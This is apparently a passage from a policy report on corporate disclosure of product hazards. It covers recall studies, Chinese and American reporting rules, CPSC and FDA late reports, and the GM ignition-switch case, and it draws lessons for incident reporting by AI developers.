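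Researchers disagree about which companies gain most by disclosing bad news themselves. In two further experiments, Fennis and Stroebe varied the company's reputation and found that disclosure helped only companies with a poor one. They argue that people don't expect a disreputable company to volunteer bad news, so they are pleasantly surprised when it does. If someone else breaks the news, they argue, people suspect a disreputable company of a cover-up but give a respected one the benefit of the doubt.

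In *Should the shady steal thunder?*, Beldad, Laar and Hegner (2018) asked 273 Dutch participants about an organization in crisis, varying its reputation, who broke the news, and whether the crisis involved a harmful product or immoral conduct. They seem to have found that confessing benefits organizations with a good reputation instead, so it is hard to say whether an AI developer with a strong reputation for safety would gain more or less from it than a less trusted rival.

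The firms that customers would reward most for disclosing are not necessarily the quickest to disclose. If Fennis and Stroebe are right, disreputable firms have the most to gain by coming forward. But in the car data from Eilert and her coauthors, severity added less delay for brands with a reputation for reliability.

### From imaginary decisions to real ones

These experiments are better at showing what influences a decision than at predicting how often people will make it. Suppose that in practice 40% of managers would recall a device if they didn't understand its defect, and 60% would if they did. In an experiment, managers may want to impress the researchers, so the figures might be 60% and 80%. Both would be too high, but the 20-point difference would still be correct.

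The difference itself could be wrong if real decisions involve pressures the experiment leaves out. The managers in Ball and colleagues' experiment answered as individuals, whereas a company usually involves several departments in a recall. If its lawyers insist on a recall whenever a patient could die, the managers' interest in the root cause may not affect those decisions. If the lawyers worry mainly about lawsuits, they may reinforce the managers' wish to wait.

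Lawyers and communication staff often want different things. *How to tell the crisis* notes that standard advice on crisis communication favors quick and full disclosure, but organizations often hesitate or stay silent for fear of the social and legal consequences. Claeys and Opgenhaffen interviewed communication staff for *Why practitioners do (not) apply crisis communication theory in practice*. According to Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, those interviews showed that organizations often hold back information early in a crisis because they know little and may have to correct it later, a problem that a student reading a finished news story doesn't see.

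The experiments also leave out personal stakes. A medical device study described by the University of Illinois found that companies recalled devices later when their chief executives owned more stock. Ball mentions a working paper in which new chief executives of consumer goods companies tended to announce several recalls early, when people were likely to blame their predecessors. A manager in an experiment owns no shares in the imaginary company and has no predecessor to blame. A founder who still runs an AI company also has no predecessor to blame, but usually owns a great deal of stock.

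The largest gap in applying this evidence to AI developers is that Ball and colleagues asked managers whether they would recall a product, not whether they would tell anyone about the problem. A developer can fix a model without telling anyone, so a factor that makes its managers quicker to act may not make them more likely to disclose.

### Goodwill and the share price

A company can win goodwill by confessing even when its shares fall, because the experiments compare it with a company that someone else exposed, whereas event studies compare its share price with what would be expected without the news.

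Suppose a company worth $10 billion finds a defect that nobody outside suspects. If it announces the defect, repairs and lawsuits will cost $150 million and lost customers another $50 million. If a journalist exposes it, repairs and lawsuits will still cost $150 million, but angry customers will cost $250 million. On the day the company confesses, its shares fall by 2%, or $200 million. Had the journalist exposed it, they would have fallen by 4%. The company's honesty has saved it $200 million, but its shareholders see only the loss. (Hiding the defect would still have been cheaper on average if the chance of exposure had been below 50%.)

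Investors and the public also care about different things. Someone who reads that a company has admitted a fault can admire it without ever buying its products, and that admiration doesn't help the company cover the cost of repairs.

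## Studies of new reporting rules, penalties and late reports

Firms probably won't reveal hazards out of goodwill alone, so governments also rely on reporting duties and penalties. When a government changes its rules, researchers can compare what the same firms did before and after, but few have done so. The most useful comparison comes from China, where carmakers often took no action over faults that had led them to recall the same models in the United States.

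### Recalls that stopped at the border

In 2009 Volkswagen recalled cars in the United States because of a gearbox problem. When Chinese drivers complained about the same problem in 2012, the company told the regulator that the fault had nothing to do with safety and that it would not recall the cars. In cases like this, the American recall proves that the maker knew about the fault, so Geng and Shi collected them to test their model of when firms cover up defects.

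Their data cover 6,033 car models on sale in China between 2004 and 2020, where a model is a specific version such as the 2015 Toyota Camry. For each model in each year, they recorded whether the maker had recalled it in China and whether it had recalled the American version within the past year. They compared each model with itself in other years and removed changes that affected all models, such as a general rise in recalls, so lasting differences between models, such as quality, can't explain the results.

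An American recall raised the chance of a Chinese recall by 12.4 to 13.5 percentage points. This is a rise in probability, not a recall rate, though Geng and Shi write that makers recall only 12% to 13% of the affected models in China. If a model had a 5% chance of a recall in an ordinary year and an 18% chance after an American recall, the rise would be 13 points but the recall rate would be 18%. In their raw data, for most types of part, makers also recalled between 30% and 42% of the models in China, though often for a different fault. After American recalls for seat belts, for instance, makers recalled 35% of the models in China, but only 10% for their seat belts.

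Taiwan requires carmakers to match any foreign recall that applies to cars sold there, and between 2008 and 2016 they matched more than 74% of them. Because this is a raw rate, the fair comparison is with mainland China's 30% to 42%, not 13%, and Taiwan's rate is still about twice as high.

Some of the difference may come from the cars rather than the law. Most foreign-brand cars in mainland China are built in local factories that the foreign company runs with a Chinese state-owned partner, and they may not contain the faulty part that prompted an American recall. An American recall raised the chance of a Chinese one by 15.1 percentage points for imported models but only 11.3 for locally built ones. Geng and Shi attribute that gap to the state-owned partners' political connections, but differences in parts could also explain it.

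### China's 2012 reform

China's first recall rules, from 2004, didn't require carmakers to tell the regulator about recalls abroad, and most foreign carmakers didn't. After Toyota's pedal scandal in 2010, the government drafted new rules that made such reports compulsory. These took effect in January 2013, but Geng and Shi treat 2012 as the start because carmakers already expected the rules by then.

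Before the reform, an American recall raised the chance of a Chinese recall by 9.1 percentage points. Afterwards it raised it by 14.9 points. The improvement of 5.8 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 9 points. (Geng and Shi call it a 40% increase, but 5.8 is 63% of 9.1. It makes up about 40% of the later figure.)

The reporting duty may not explain the whole effect, because the same reform changed several other things. It raised the largest penalty from 30,000 yuan (about $5,000) to between 1% and 10% of the revenue from the defective products, and the regulator could stop a firm from selling in China. The regulator also gained the power to open investigations in response to consumer complaints. The reform therefore raised both the detection probability and the concealment penalty in the basic disclosure inequality, and we can't tell from the data which of them mattered.

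The timing raises another doubt, because estimates for individual years don't become statistically significant until 2015, two years after the rules took effect. Enforcement may have taken time to build up, but recalls of Takata's faulty airbags were also spreading around the world in those years. A recall that many makers carry out everywhere would narrow the gap between China and the United States even if Chinese law had no effect.

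Geng and Shi also checked whether the gap was already narrowing before 2012 and found no sign of it. This check is weak because only about 300 of the roughly 3,000 cases in which a model had a recent American recall came before the reform. They could easily have missed a modest trend.

Anyone could look up American recalls on NHTSA's website, so if the reporting duty helped, it wasn't by revealing secrets. It may have saved the Chinese regulator the search. It may also have made it harder for companies to play down a fault, since a company can't easily claim that a gearbox fault is harmless in the same file in which it reports having recalled the gearbox elsewhere.

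Publicity may have a similar effect. The Chinese regulator posts some foreign recalls on its website, and when it had posted an American recall, the chance of a Chinese recall rose by a further 4.5 percentage points. But the regulator may choose the most serious recalls to post, and the result is no longer statistically significant when Geng and Shi allow each car model its own trend. They also found that car buyers in 2019 didn't react to recalls in general, but were 10% to 13% less likely to buy a model after the regulator had posted a safety-related American recall of it. A firm that has already lost those sales has less to gain by refusing to recall the model in China.

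### Early warnings under the TREAD Act

The *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act* (2000), which the U.S. Congress passed after a recall of Firestone tires, had already imposed a similar duty on carmakers in the United States. They must report foreign recalls of similar vehicles within five working days. According to Geng and Shi's comparison of the two countries' laws, people who mislead the American regulator or fail to report can face up to 15 years in prison, though a safe harbor encourages them to come forward.

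The Act also created early warning reports, which larger vehicle makers have sent to NHTSA every quarter since 2003. Part of each report gives only counts, so a maker might state that it received 212 complaints about a model's steering without describing any of them. The rest consists of individual records, including every claim that a defect caused a death or injury, and copies of reports in which the maker's own staff describe a failure. The reports are meant to help NHTSA spot a dangerous pattern before the maker has decided whether it amounts to a defect.

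No published study seems to have measured whether the Act made carmakers recall sooner, and NHTSA's own claims are modest. In a filing about the paperwork burden, NHTSA wrote that early warning data had helped it identify problems and that some of the resulting investigations had influenced recalls. Christina Morgan, who ran the agency's early warning division, said the data had prompted some investigations on their own but were most useful as support for other evidence, according to *EWR* by Safety Research & Strategies, a research firm that often criticizes NHTSA.

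*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, gives reasons to expect reporting rules to have little effect. Carmakers sorted incidents from cars with over 15,000 components into 24 broad categories. If an airbag part inside a seat failed, a carmaker could file the incident under airbags, seats or the electrical system, and NHTSA gave no advice on which to choose. NHTSA staff said that some carmakers avoided the word "fire" and wrote "strange odor" instead. NHTSA also didn't work out what the figures would look like if there were no defects, so its analysts couldn't distinguish a real trend from chance.

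NHTSA seldom checked whether the reports were complete. It could inspect manufacturers' records but had never done so, and the head of its defects office told the auditors that it relied on the "honor system". It could also request the documents behind the figures, but these requests fell from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to four a year in 2010–2014.

Some makers left deaths and injuries out of their reports, whether deliberately or through carelessness. In late 2011 or early 2012, NHTSA asked Honda about inconsistencies in its reports, but it took no action until October 2014, when Honda admitted leaving out about 1,700 death and injury claims. A law firm that did an audit for Honda blamed forms that staff had filled in or coded wrongly, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Behind the Honda $70 Million Fine*. NHTSA also discovered in 2004 that a large maker of recreational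 vehicles wasn't reporting deaths and injuries, but did nothing about it for almost ten years.

Comparing makers could have alerted NHTSA to such gaps. From 2004 to 2013, General Motors filed one death or injury report for every 1,524 vehicles it sold. Chrysler filed one for every 4,167 vehicles in 2004–2008 and one for every 8,329 in 2009–2013, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Elective Warning Reports Redux*. A fivefold difference is hard to explain by safer cars or customers less inclined to sue, though either may have contributed. NHTSA later fined Chrysler for failing to supply adequate safety information over about a dozen years.

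NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023), a report to Congress, concluded that the most effective information had been individual records, foreign recalls and makers' messages to their dealers. Counts of complaints and field reports had been the least effective and were expensive to compile. NHTSA proposed to replace most counts with individual records and to collect death and injury claims monthly instead of quarterly.

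NHTSA also proposed that makers send it a list, every two months, of the possible safety problems they were evaluating internally. Makers don't currently have to report problems at this stage, which is often the longest part of the delay. The list would show NHTSA when a maker began to take a problem seriously, long before the maker formally decided that a defect existed. Polinsky and Shavell's argument about testing implies that the list could also give firms a reason not to open an evaluation.

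Another change could have shown whether publicity speeds up recalls. NHTSA kept all early warning data confidential until September 10, 2008, when it began to put some of it online, according to its *Public Release of EWR Data*. A researcher could compare time to recall before and after that date, but the financial crisis reached its worst point the same month, and General Motors and Chrysler went bankrupt within a year, so it would be hard to tell whether publicity caused any difference.

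### Heavier penalties

NHTSA imposed over $126 million in penalties on carmakers in 2014, more than in its previous 43 years combined, according to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA's Automaker Fines Reach Historic Levels* (2015).

Carmakers kept breaking the rules. NHTSA found that about 40% of Mercedes-Benz's recalls from 2016 to 2018 were out of compliance, and faulted the company for repeatedly writing to owners after the 60-day limit (The Truth About Cars, *Mercedes to Pay $13 Million U.S. Regulatory Fine As NHTSA Keeps Watch*, 2019). Ford later agreed to a $165 million penalty, partly because NHTSA thought Ford had been too slow to recall more than 620,000 vehicles with faulty rearview cameras. Ford disputed this. According to Ratchet+Wrench's *NHTSA Fines Ford $165M, Orders Overhaul of its Process for Issuing Recalls*, Ford issued the recall in September 2020, two months after NHTSA contacted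 it about complaints.

These cases show that heavy penalties didn't end late reporting, but the penalties may still have had some effect. Other manufacturers may have started reporting sooner without anyone noticing, and NHTSA may have caught violations that it would once have missed.

For household goods, a 2008 act of Congress raised the maximum civil penalty that the CPSC could seek for a related series of violations from $1.825 million to $15 million. Most CPSC penalties are for reporting a hazard late.

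The old maximum fine was a weak deterrent. Suppose a recall costs $20 million and a firm caught hiding the hazard pays only the fine on top of that. With a fine of $1.825 million, the firm gains by coming forward only if its chance of exposure is above 92%. With a fine of $15 million, the threshold falls to 57%. Actual fines before the change averaged about $452,000, which puts the threshold at 98%. In practice, lawsuits and lost customers add to the concealment penalty, but the fine itself can't have worried many large companies.

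It is not known whether firms reported more or sooner after the increase. The best available figures come from a 2016 statement published by the CPSC, in which its chairman, Elliot Kaye, and Commissioner Robert Adler defended higher penalties. They wrote that firms file 500 to 600 hazard reports a year, and that about 5,300 reports over ten years had led to 120 penalties. They did not give separate figures for the years before and after the increase.

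Those figures are also weak evidence of how likely a firm that stays silent is to be caught. The 120 penalties equal 2.3% of the reports, but every firm counted had eventually reported, and many had done so on time. Nearly 40% of the penalties concerned children's clothes with drawstrings, often from small companies that paid small amounts, so penalties for other products were even rarer.

A proper comparison would be difficult even with yearly figures. The new maximum penalty applied from August 2009, but most settlements up to 2013 concerned earlier conduct and fell under the old limit, so firms saw few large penalties for years. The same act set strict limits on lead in children's products and created a public database of complaints. Either change could have increased the number of reports even if the higher penalties had no effect.

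Kaye was convinced that some firms still treated penalties as a cost of doing business. He described companies that decided to get through the selling season, report afterwards and pay the penalty. He and Adler added that $15 million was a "rounding error" for many of the corporations the agency dealt with. The Senate had at one point considered a limit of $100 million.

Two other commissioners, Ann Marie Buerkle and Joseph Mohorovic, had reservations about the growing penalties. Kaye and Adler, who are hardly neutral, summarize the complaints they had heard from colleagues and companies. Critics said the agency didn't explain how it set the amounts and imposed similar penalties for products with very different injury records. They also accused it of judging firms by facts that emerged only later. Mohorovic suggested the agency publish anonymous details of its settlements so that other firms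 could learn from them.

Kaye and Adler replied that the agency's letters to firms carefully trace what each firm knew and when. They also argued that a penalty should depend more on the risk than on the number of injuries, because otherwise a firm would be tempted to wait and see whether anyone got hurt. They responded less convincingly to the criticism about the lack of explanation, blaming the firms, which could agree to publish the details of their settlements but usually refused.

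A higher maximum penalty gives a firm a reason to report sooner only if the firm expects a larger penalty for a longer delay. Firms can't expect that if, as the critics say, it is unclear how the agency sets the amount.

### Confidentiality and the number of reports

Part of the CPSC's secrecy dates from 1981, when Congress generally barred the agency from publishing what firms tell it in hazard reports. Kaye and Adler write that industry lobbyists had argued that confidentiality would encourage firms to report, but that the number of reports fell by 20% the following year. They take the figure from a 1983 law review article that Adler wrote with Teresa Schwartz.

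In 2008 Nancy Nord, then acting chairman of the CPSC, took the opposite view. She opposed giving the agency more freedom to publish information about hazards because she thought firms would then report less.

A 20% fall in one year is hard to reconcile with a large benefit from confidentiality, but it is much weaker evidence that confidentiality discourages reports. In 1981 the Reagan administration was cutting the agency's budget and promising lighter regulation, so firms may have reported less because they no longer expected trouble if they stayed silent. A recession also began that year, and firms that launch fewer products have fewer hazards to report. Nobody appears to have compared the CPSC's figures with those of an agency whose secrecy rules stayed the same.

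The fall in reports could also be consistent with the model by Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, which supports keeping investigations confidential. In the model, confidentiality increases reports of severe but uncertain defects and reduces reports of some moderate ones. If moderate hazards are more common than severe ones, the total could fall even as reports of the most important hazards increased. Testing this would require data on how serious the reported hazards were before and after 1981.

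The British car regulator keeps information confidential only until its investigation ends, but the CPSC may have to wait months for a settlement or the firm's consent before it can disclose anything. A short, fixed period of confidentiality might preserve most of the incentive to report while informing consumers sooner, though no country seems to have tested this.

### How late the late reports are

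*Hazardous Waits* (Lincoln, 2008) covers the 46 cases since 2002 in which the CPSC had fined a firm for reporting late and the product had been recalled. Taylor Lincoln worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that was campaigning for the higher penalties. He found that firms waited an average of 993 days after learning of a hazard before they told the agency. The agency then took at least another 209 days, on average, to tell the public. The table shows five of the cases.

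| Product | Days before the firm reported | Further days before the recall | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graco infant swings | At least 2,954 | Not known | $4 million, covering several products |
| Hoover vacuum cleaners | 1,913 | 279 | $750,000 |
| Krups coffee makers | At least 1,370 | At least 41 | $500,000 |
| Polaris all-terrain vehicles (oil lines) | At least 673 | At least 776 | $950,000, covering other models too |
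| Fisher-Price toy farm | 184 | 40 | $975,000 |

The average of 993 days describes only firms that the CPSC caught and fined, so it doesn't show how long a typical firm takes.

Hoover knew by November 1999 that a switch in some of its vacuum cleaners could overheat and catch fire. It redesigned the switch, fitted the new one to similar models in its warehouses and told repair shops to fix any machine that came in. It didn't tell the CPSC until July 2004, after the agency had asked for a report. Polaris made four engineering changes and sent its dealers five alerts about oil lines that sprayed hot oil, but it too reported only when the agency asked. Both firms repaired what they could without telling the public, which is what the economic models predict AI developers will do when they can fix an AI model quietly.

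The fines also bore little relation to the length of the delay. Krups waited more than seven times as long as Fisher-Price and paid about half as much. Fisher-Price's toy had sent a small child to surgery, so the CPSC may have had good reasons for the difference. But if another year of delay adds little to the fine, a firm that is already late has almost no reason to hurry. Delay can even save it money, because customers throw away old products and there are fewer left to recall.

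The CPSC's delay made up about a sixth of the total. Some of that time presumably went into checking the hazard and arranging a remedy. Lincoln also blamed a staff shortage and firms' right to sue to block publication, which led the agency to negotiate each announcement with the firm. In the Polaris case, negotiation and delay at the agency took longer than the firm's delay in reporting. A law that only speeds up reports to the regulator may therefore help consumers less than it appears to.

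In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) analyzed a much larger and more recent sample of 4.4 million reports that device makers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. Each report should state when the maker learned of the event, so the researchers could count the days from then until the FDA received the report. The usual limit is 30 days.

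Makers met the deadline in 71.0% of reports. They filed 4.5% between 31 and 180 days after learning of the event, and 9.1% later than that. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. The BMJ Group press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* states that makers missed the deadline for over 1.2 million reports, but that is correct only if every report without a usable date was late. About 600,000 reports, or 16% of those with usable dates, were demonstrably late.

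Two-thirds of the late reports came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Delays that long look like the result of backlogs, or of firms deciding much later that they should have reported an old complaint. Firms that were only a little slow would mostly miss the deadline by days or weeks.

| Type of event | Reports | Demonstrably late | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
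| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

Device makers were late about half as often in reporting deaths as in reporting malfunctions. In car recalls, by contrast, makers took longer over more severe problems. The difference may be due to what the law requires. A device maker has to report that a patient died and that its device may have contributed, which it can do without knowing why, but a carmaker that recalls a car has to find the cause and develop a repair.

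The riskiest class of devices had a higher share of late reports (22.4%) than the least risky class (6.9%). Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of all late reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late*, so a few companies could explain much of that gap. The devices with many late reports included infusion pumps and glucose monitors. The FDA could probably prevent many late reports by pressing the three manufacturers.

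The makers supply these dates, and the FDA has few independent reports to check them against. More than 95% of reports come from the makers, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in medical regulation. Everhart and his coauthors couldn't tell why reports were late or whether the delays had hurt anyone.

### Which features of a rule seem to matter

Carmakers in China had to report information that the regulator could verify, and their behavior seems to have improved. American carmakers sent early warning data that NHTSA didn't verify, and some left out deaths and injuries for years. Verification is the most plausible explanation for the different results, but the two programs differ in too many other ways to prove it. A reporting duty probably works best where the regulator can compare the report with a record that the firm doesn't control.

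A reporting duty probably also works better if it begins with an event rather than a decision. The device data suggest that firms can report even very serious events fairly quickly when they don't have to explain them first. This evidence compares different industries, though, and no country seems to have switched a single industry from one kind of duty to the other.

A legal duty can raise the number of reports, at least from a low base. In India, reports of harm from medical devices increased markedly after new rules took effect in 2017, according to *Implementation of adverse event reporting for medical devices, India*. Officials also made reporting easier around the same time, so the duty may not have been the main cause. Even after the increase, a country of well over a billion people had produced only about 1,900 reports in more than four years.

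The case for large penalties rests mostly on theory. No study has isolated their effect. China's reform raised penalties steeply, but it changed too many other things at once to show what the higher penalties did. A penalty that grows with every week of delay would give firms that are already late a reason to report, and it is more worth trying than raising the maximum again.

The most important measure is how long a firm takes to report a hazard after first becoming aware of it, and none of this research measures that time before and after a change in the law. Even Geng and Shi measured only whether a recall followed within a year. Claims that a particular rule makes firms disclose sooner are therefore reasonable guesses at best.

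The same evidence suggests that a short legal deadline won't by itself make AI developers report on time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar point, citing low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. An authority that asks for quarterly counts of incidents will probably learn little from them, as NHTSA did. It would do better to collect individual records that include the date the developer first knew of the incident.

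Governments could also copy the duty to report foreign recalls by requiring a developer to forward any incident report it files in another jurisdiction. This would take the developer almost no effort, and the developer would find it awkward to tell one authority that an incident was serious and another that it was trivial. But the duty wouldn't uncover incidents that the developer never reported anywhere. To check for those, an authority would need other records, such as complaints from victims, logs held by cloud providers or the findings of assessors inside the company.

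## Investigations of firms that hid defects

Recall records give dates but seldom show what happened inside a firm between the first warning and the recall. Prosecutors, regulators and lawyers hired by the firm can sometimes find out, because they can read internal emails and question employees. The ignition switch that General Motors (GM) fitted to several small cars is probably the best-documented case. People died in those cars for more than nine years before the recall, and for most of that time GM's staff didn't think they were dealing with a safety problem.

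### A switch that turned too easily

A spring-loaded plunger inside an ignition switch holds the key in the "run" position. In the Saturn Ion, first sold in 2002, and the Chevrolet Cobalt, launched in 2004, the plunger was too short to hold the key firmly. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn the key to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine would then stop, the driver would lose power steering and power brakes, and the front airbags might not inflate in a crash.

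In a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Verified Complaint* (2015), GM admitted that its staff had known the switch turned too easily. GM had specified a turning force of at least 15 newton-centimeters, but the supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the switch fell short. The engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell", but he approved it to avoid delaying production or harming its electrical performance.

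Drivers, GM employees and reporters soon complained that engines were cutting out. In November 2004 GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries into the switch. The engineers decided the stalling wasn't a safety problem, so they treated the repair as an ordinary question of cost. In March 2005 they closed the inquiry because no repair offered "an acceptable business case". GM turned down a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. One manager considered the loss of steering and brake power dangerous and wanted a repair at any price, but his colleagues disagreed.

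The label also determined who heard about the problem. At GM, investigators took suspected defects to a weekly review meeting. Only cases that the reviewers thought might be safety defects could go on to a committee that recommended recalls, and then to three vice presidents who could order them. In the summer of 2005 the reviewers decided that the switch was not a safety defect, so nobody with the power to recall the cars had to consider it.

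Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate the delay, concluded that the engineers made this decision because they didn't understand that turning the key also disabled the airbags (*Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, 2014). Some of their colleagues had understood since 2001 that airbags wouldn't work in a car without power, but apparently nobody connected this to the switch.

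### Words that staff avoided

In February 2005 GM sent its dealers a notice that the engine could stall, and told them to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings. Later that year GM replaced the notice with a more formal bulletin. The manager responsible left out the word "stall" to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. A dealer who searched for "stall" would therefore not find the bulletin, and only about 430 customers received the key insert it recommended. Valukas wrote that GM generally avoided "stall" as a "hot" word because it might suggest that the car needed a recall, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014).

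GM later taught its engineers this kind of caution. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), the settlement in which GM admitted reporting late, reproduces slides from a 2008 training session. GM told them to write "issue", "condition" or "matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". The words to avoid also included "safety", "dangerous" and "rolling sarcophagus".

Some of the advice was sensible, since an engineer can do more with a report that the wipers stop for seven or eight seconds than with one that calls them "scary for the customer". But a company that discourages its staff from writing "safety" will have trouble finding its safety problems. The session took place three years after GM misclassified the switch, so it can't have caused that mistake, but it may have made it harder to correct.

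### The unmarked repair

In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorized a better one for new cars. He kept the same part number, against GM's normal practice. Investigators later saw that the airbags failed mainly in older Cobalts, but couldn't understand why, because the newer cars appeared to have the same switch.

By then people had died, the first that GM knew of in July 2004. In November 2004 a passenger died in another Ion whose airbags failed to inflate, and the driver pleaded guilty to negligent homicide. Two teenagers died in a Cobalt in Wisconsin in October 2006. In February 2007 a police officer who had examined the car reported that the key seemed to have been in "accessory", which had kept the airbags from inflating. GM's own investigators reached the same conclusion five years later.

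In March 2010 GM recalled Cobalts for a different fault that disabled the power steering, and accepted that losing power steering was by itself a safety defect. The faulty ignition switch also disabled the power steering, among other failures, but GM didn't recall the cars for it at the time. The comparison is imperfect because the two faults may have differed in how often they occurred. Still, GM handled similar dangers in the same car very differently, depending on how its staff had labeled them.

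### NHTSA's decisions in 2007 and 2010

NHTSA reviewed the Cobalt's airbag failures in 2007 and 2010. Both times it decided it lacked the data to open a formal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2014), which noted that GM hadn't told the agency about the defect.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) summarizes an inquiry by the committee's Republican majority staff, who found that NHTSA had enough information by 2007 to identify a possible defect. The agency had the Wisconsin police report and three crash investigations it had commissioned, but its staff didn't understand how airbags worked in newer cars.

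GM's labels may have confused NHTSA too. In *NHTSA's Efforts To Identify Safety-Related Vehicle Defects* (2015), Calvin Scovel, the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that GM had filed one early warning report about the switch under "Engine and Engine Cooling" and another under "Electrical". GM had filed a fatal Cobalt crash as involving none of the listed parts, although the attached police report mentioned both the switch and the airbags. Even so, when NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems in 2011, the Cobalt ranked second for injuries and fourth for deaths.

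### Lawyers, committees and the last twenty months

GM's lawyers noticed the pattern before its safety investigators did, because they were handling claims from the crashes. By early 2011 some of the lawyers knew that several cases involved an "anomaly" in the ignition. In July they called a meeting with the investigators, which was unusual, and the investigators assigned someone to look into the problem.

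He had made little progress by March 2012, when a group of engineers visited a scrapyard to look for an electrical fault. One of them noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned, so they bought scales for weighing fish from a bait shop and measured the force needed to turn it. Within a day, an engineer had found the 2005 bulletin and identified the switch as the probable cause. In May, tests with better equipment confirmed that the switches were weak.

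GM still took about 20 months to tell NHTSA. Managers discussed the switch in meetings outside the formal recall process. They wanted an affordable repair, enough parts, and a full explanation of why newer cars were safe. The engineer who knew the explanation denied having changed the switch. In July 2012 a newly hired lawyer asked why GM hadn't recalled the Cobalt. Colleagues replied that the engineers were working on a solution, and the lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could.

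In April 2013 a lawyer for the family of a woman killed in Georgia showed the engineer x-rays of an old switch and a new one, which had plungers of different lengths. GM hired an expert to study the difference, and GM's investigator paused his own work. Another driver died in Quebec that June.

The switch case finally entered the formal process on November 5, 2013. Two days later GM told NHTSA that in 2012 it had taken an average of 13 days to get from this stage to a decision. Managers moved the deciding meeting for the switch from November 18 to December 3 and then to December 17, when the executives asked for more study. The executives approved the recall on January 31, 2014, 87 days after the case entered the process, and GM reported the defect on February 7. It later expanded the recall to 2.19 million cars in the United States.

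GM's time to recall depends almost entirely on the starting point.

| Starting point | Date | Time until GM reported the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's tests show a weak switch | 2001 | More than 12 years |
| Engineers open their first inquiry | November 2004 | More than 9 years |
| Police officer links the switch to the airbags | February 2007 | 7 years |
| Lawyers meet the safety investigators | July 2011 | 2½ years |
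| Engineers trace the airbag failures to the switch | Spring 2012 | About 20 months |
| Executives decide to recall | January 31, 2014 | 5 working days |

Counted from the formal decision, GM met the legal deadline.

### What the delay cost

In May 2014 GM agreed to pay a civil penalty of $35 million, or about $16 per vehicle, for reporting a defect late. This was the legal maximum for a related series of violations. Without that cap, the maximum fine of $7,000 per vehicle would have come to about $15.3 billion.

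General Motors' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014), an internal paper that Congress published, estimated that recalling about 710,000 vehicles would cost between $14.2 million and $37.7 million, or $20 to $53 per vehicle. Rupp and Taylor's findings suggest that GM would recall the vehicles voluntarily at such a low cost. But GM's engineers couldn't weigh the cost against the deaths a recall would prevent while they believed the defect was only a nuisance.

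In September 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle a criminal case. Prosecutors charged it with concealing the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud, because its dealers had sold about 800 used cars with the faulty switch under a certificate that covered the ignition. They deferred the prosecution for three years and, according to Bloomberg's *GM to pay $900 million after probe* (2015), charged no individuals.

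Prosecutors had to charge these other offenses because Congress had set no criminal penalty for failing to report a vehicle defect. Geng and Shi's summary that a failure to report can itself lead to prison is therefore too broad.

GM acknowledged 15 deaths, counting only crashes in which the switch may have kept the front airbags from inflating. Bloomberg reports at least 124 deaths, which matches the number of death claims accepted by the compensation fund GM set up.

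### Concealment or failure to recognize the danger

Valukas's team interviewed more than 230 people and collected over 41 million documents for GM's internal investigation. He found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up, according to *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) from NAFUSA, an association of former federal prosecutors. He described an "astonishing number of committees" and could not identify who had made the decisions.

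There is good evidence that GM's staff mostly failed to recognize the danger before 2012. GM publicly admitted in 2005 that a driver could switch off the engine by accident, which would be odd if it was hiding a lethal defect. NHTSA's staff, who had no reason to protect GM, also missed the connection with the airbags. The Regulatory Review's *A Guide to Recent Automotive Industry Fines and Recalls* recounts that a GM engineer spoke in a 2013 deposition of a "business decision not to fix" the problem. That phrase could describe a decision about a known danger or about something staff considered a nuisance.

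The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, rejected this account in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, arguing that GM knew stalling was dangerous even if the airbags worked. Carmakers had issued more than 300 safety recalls for stalling, and GM had lost a court case on the question. The missing word in the 2005 bulletin also shows that at least one manager knew how NHTSA might react. Valukas was not a neutral outsider either, since prosecutors addressed the 2015 settlement to him and two colleagues as GM's lawyers.

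The evidence of concealment is much stronger from the spring of 2012 onward. Engineers, supervisors, lawyers and GM's safety director knew of the danger, kept the case out of the normal process, and met NHTSA several times without mentioning it. They seem to have wanted time to prepare rather than to hide the defect forever, but the delay still left drivers at risk.

Misclassification therefore probably explains more of GM's delay than concealment does, accounting for over seven of the nine years after the first inquiry. A heavier penalty for concealment might have shortened the last 20 months, but it would have done little before then because few people at GM thought they had anything to conceal.

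### Toyota's accelerator pedals

Toyota concealed its defects more deliberately. In March 2014 it signed an agreement with the same prosecutors and paid $1.2 billion. It admitted misleading American customers about two causes of unintended acceleration, which were floor mats that could trap the accelerator pedal and pedals that stuck by themselves.

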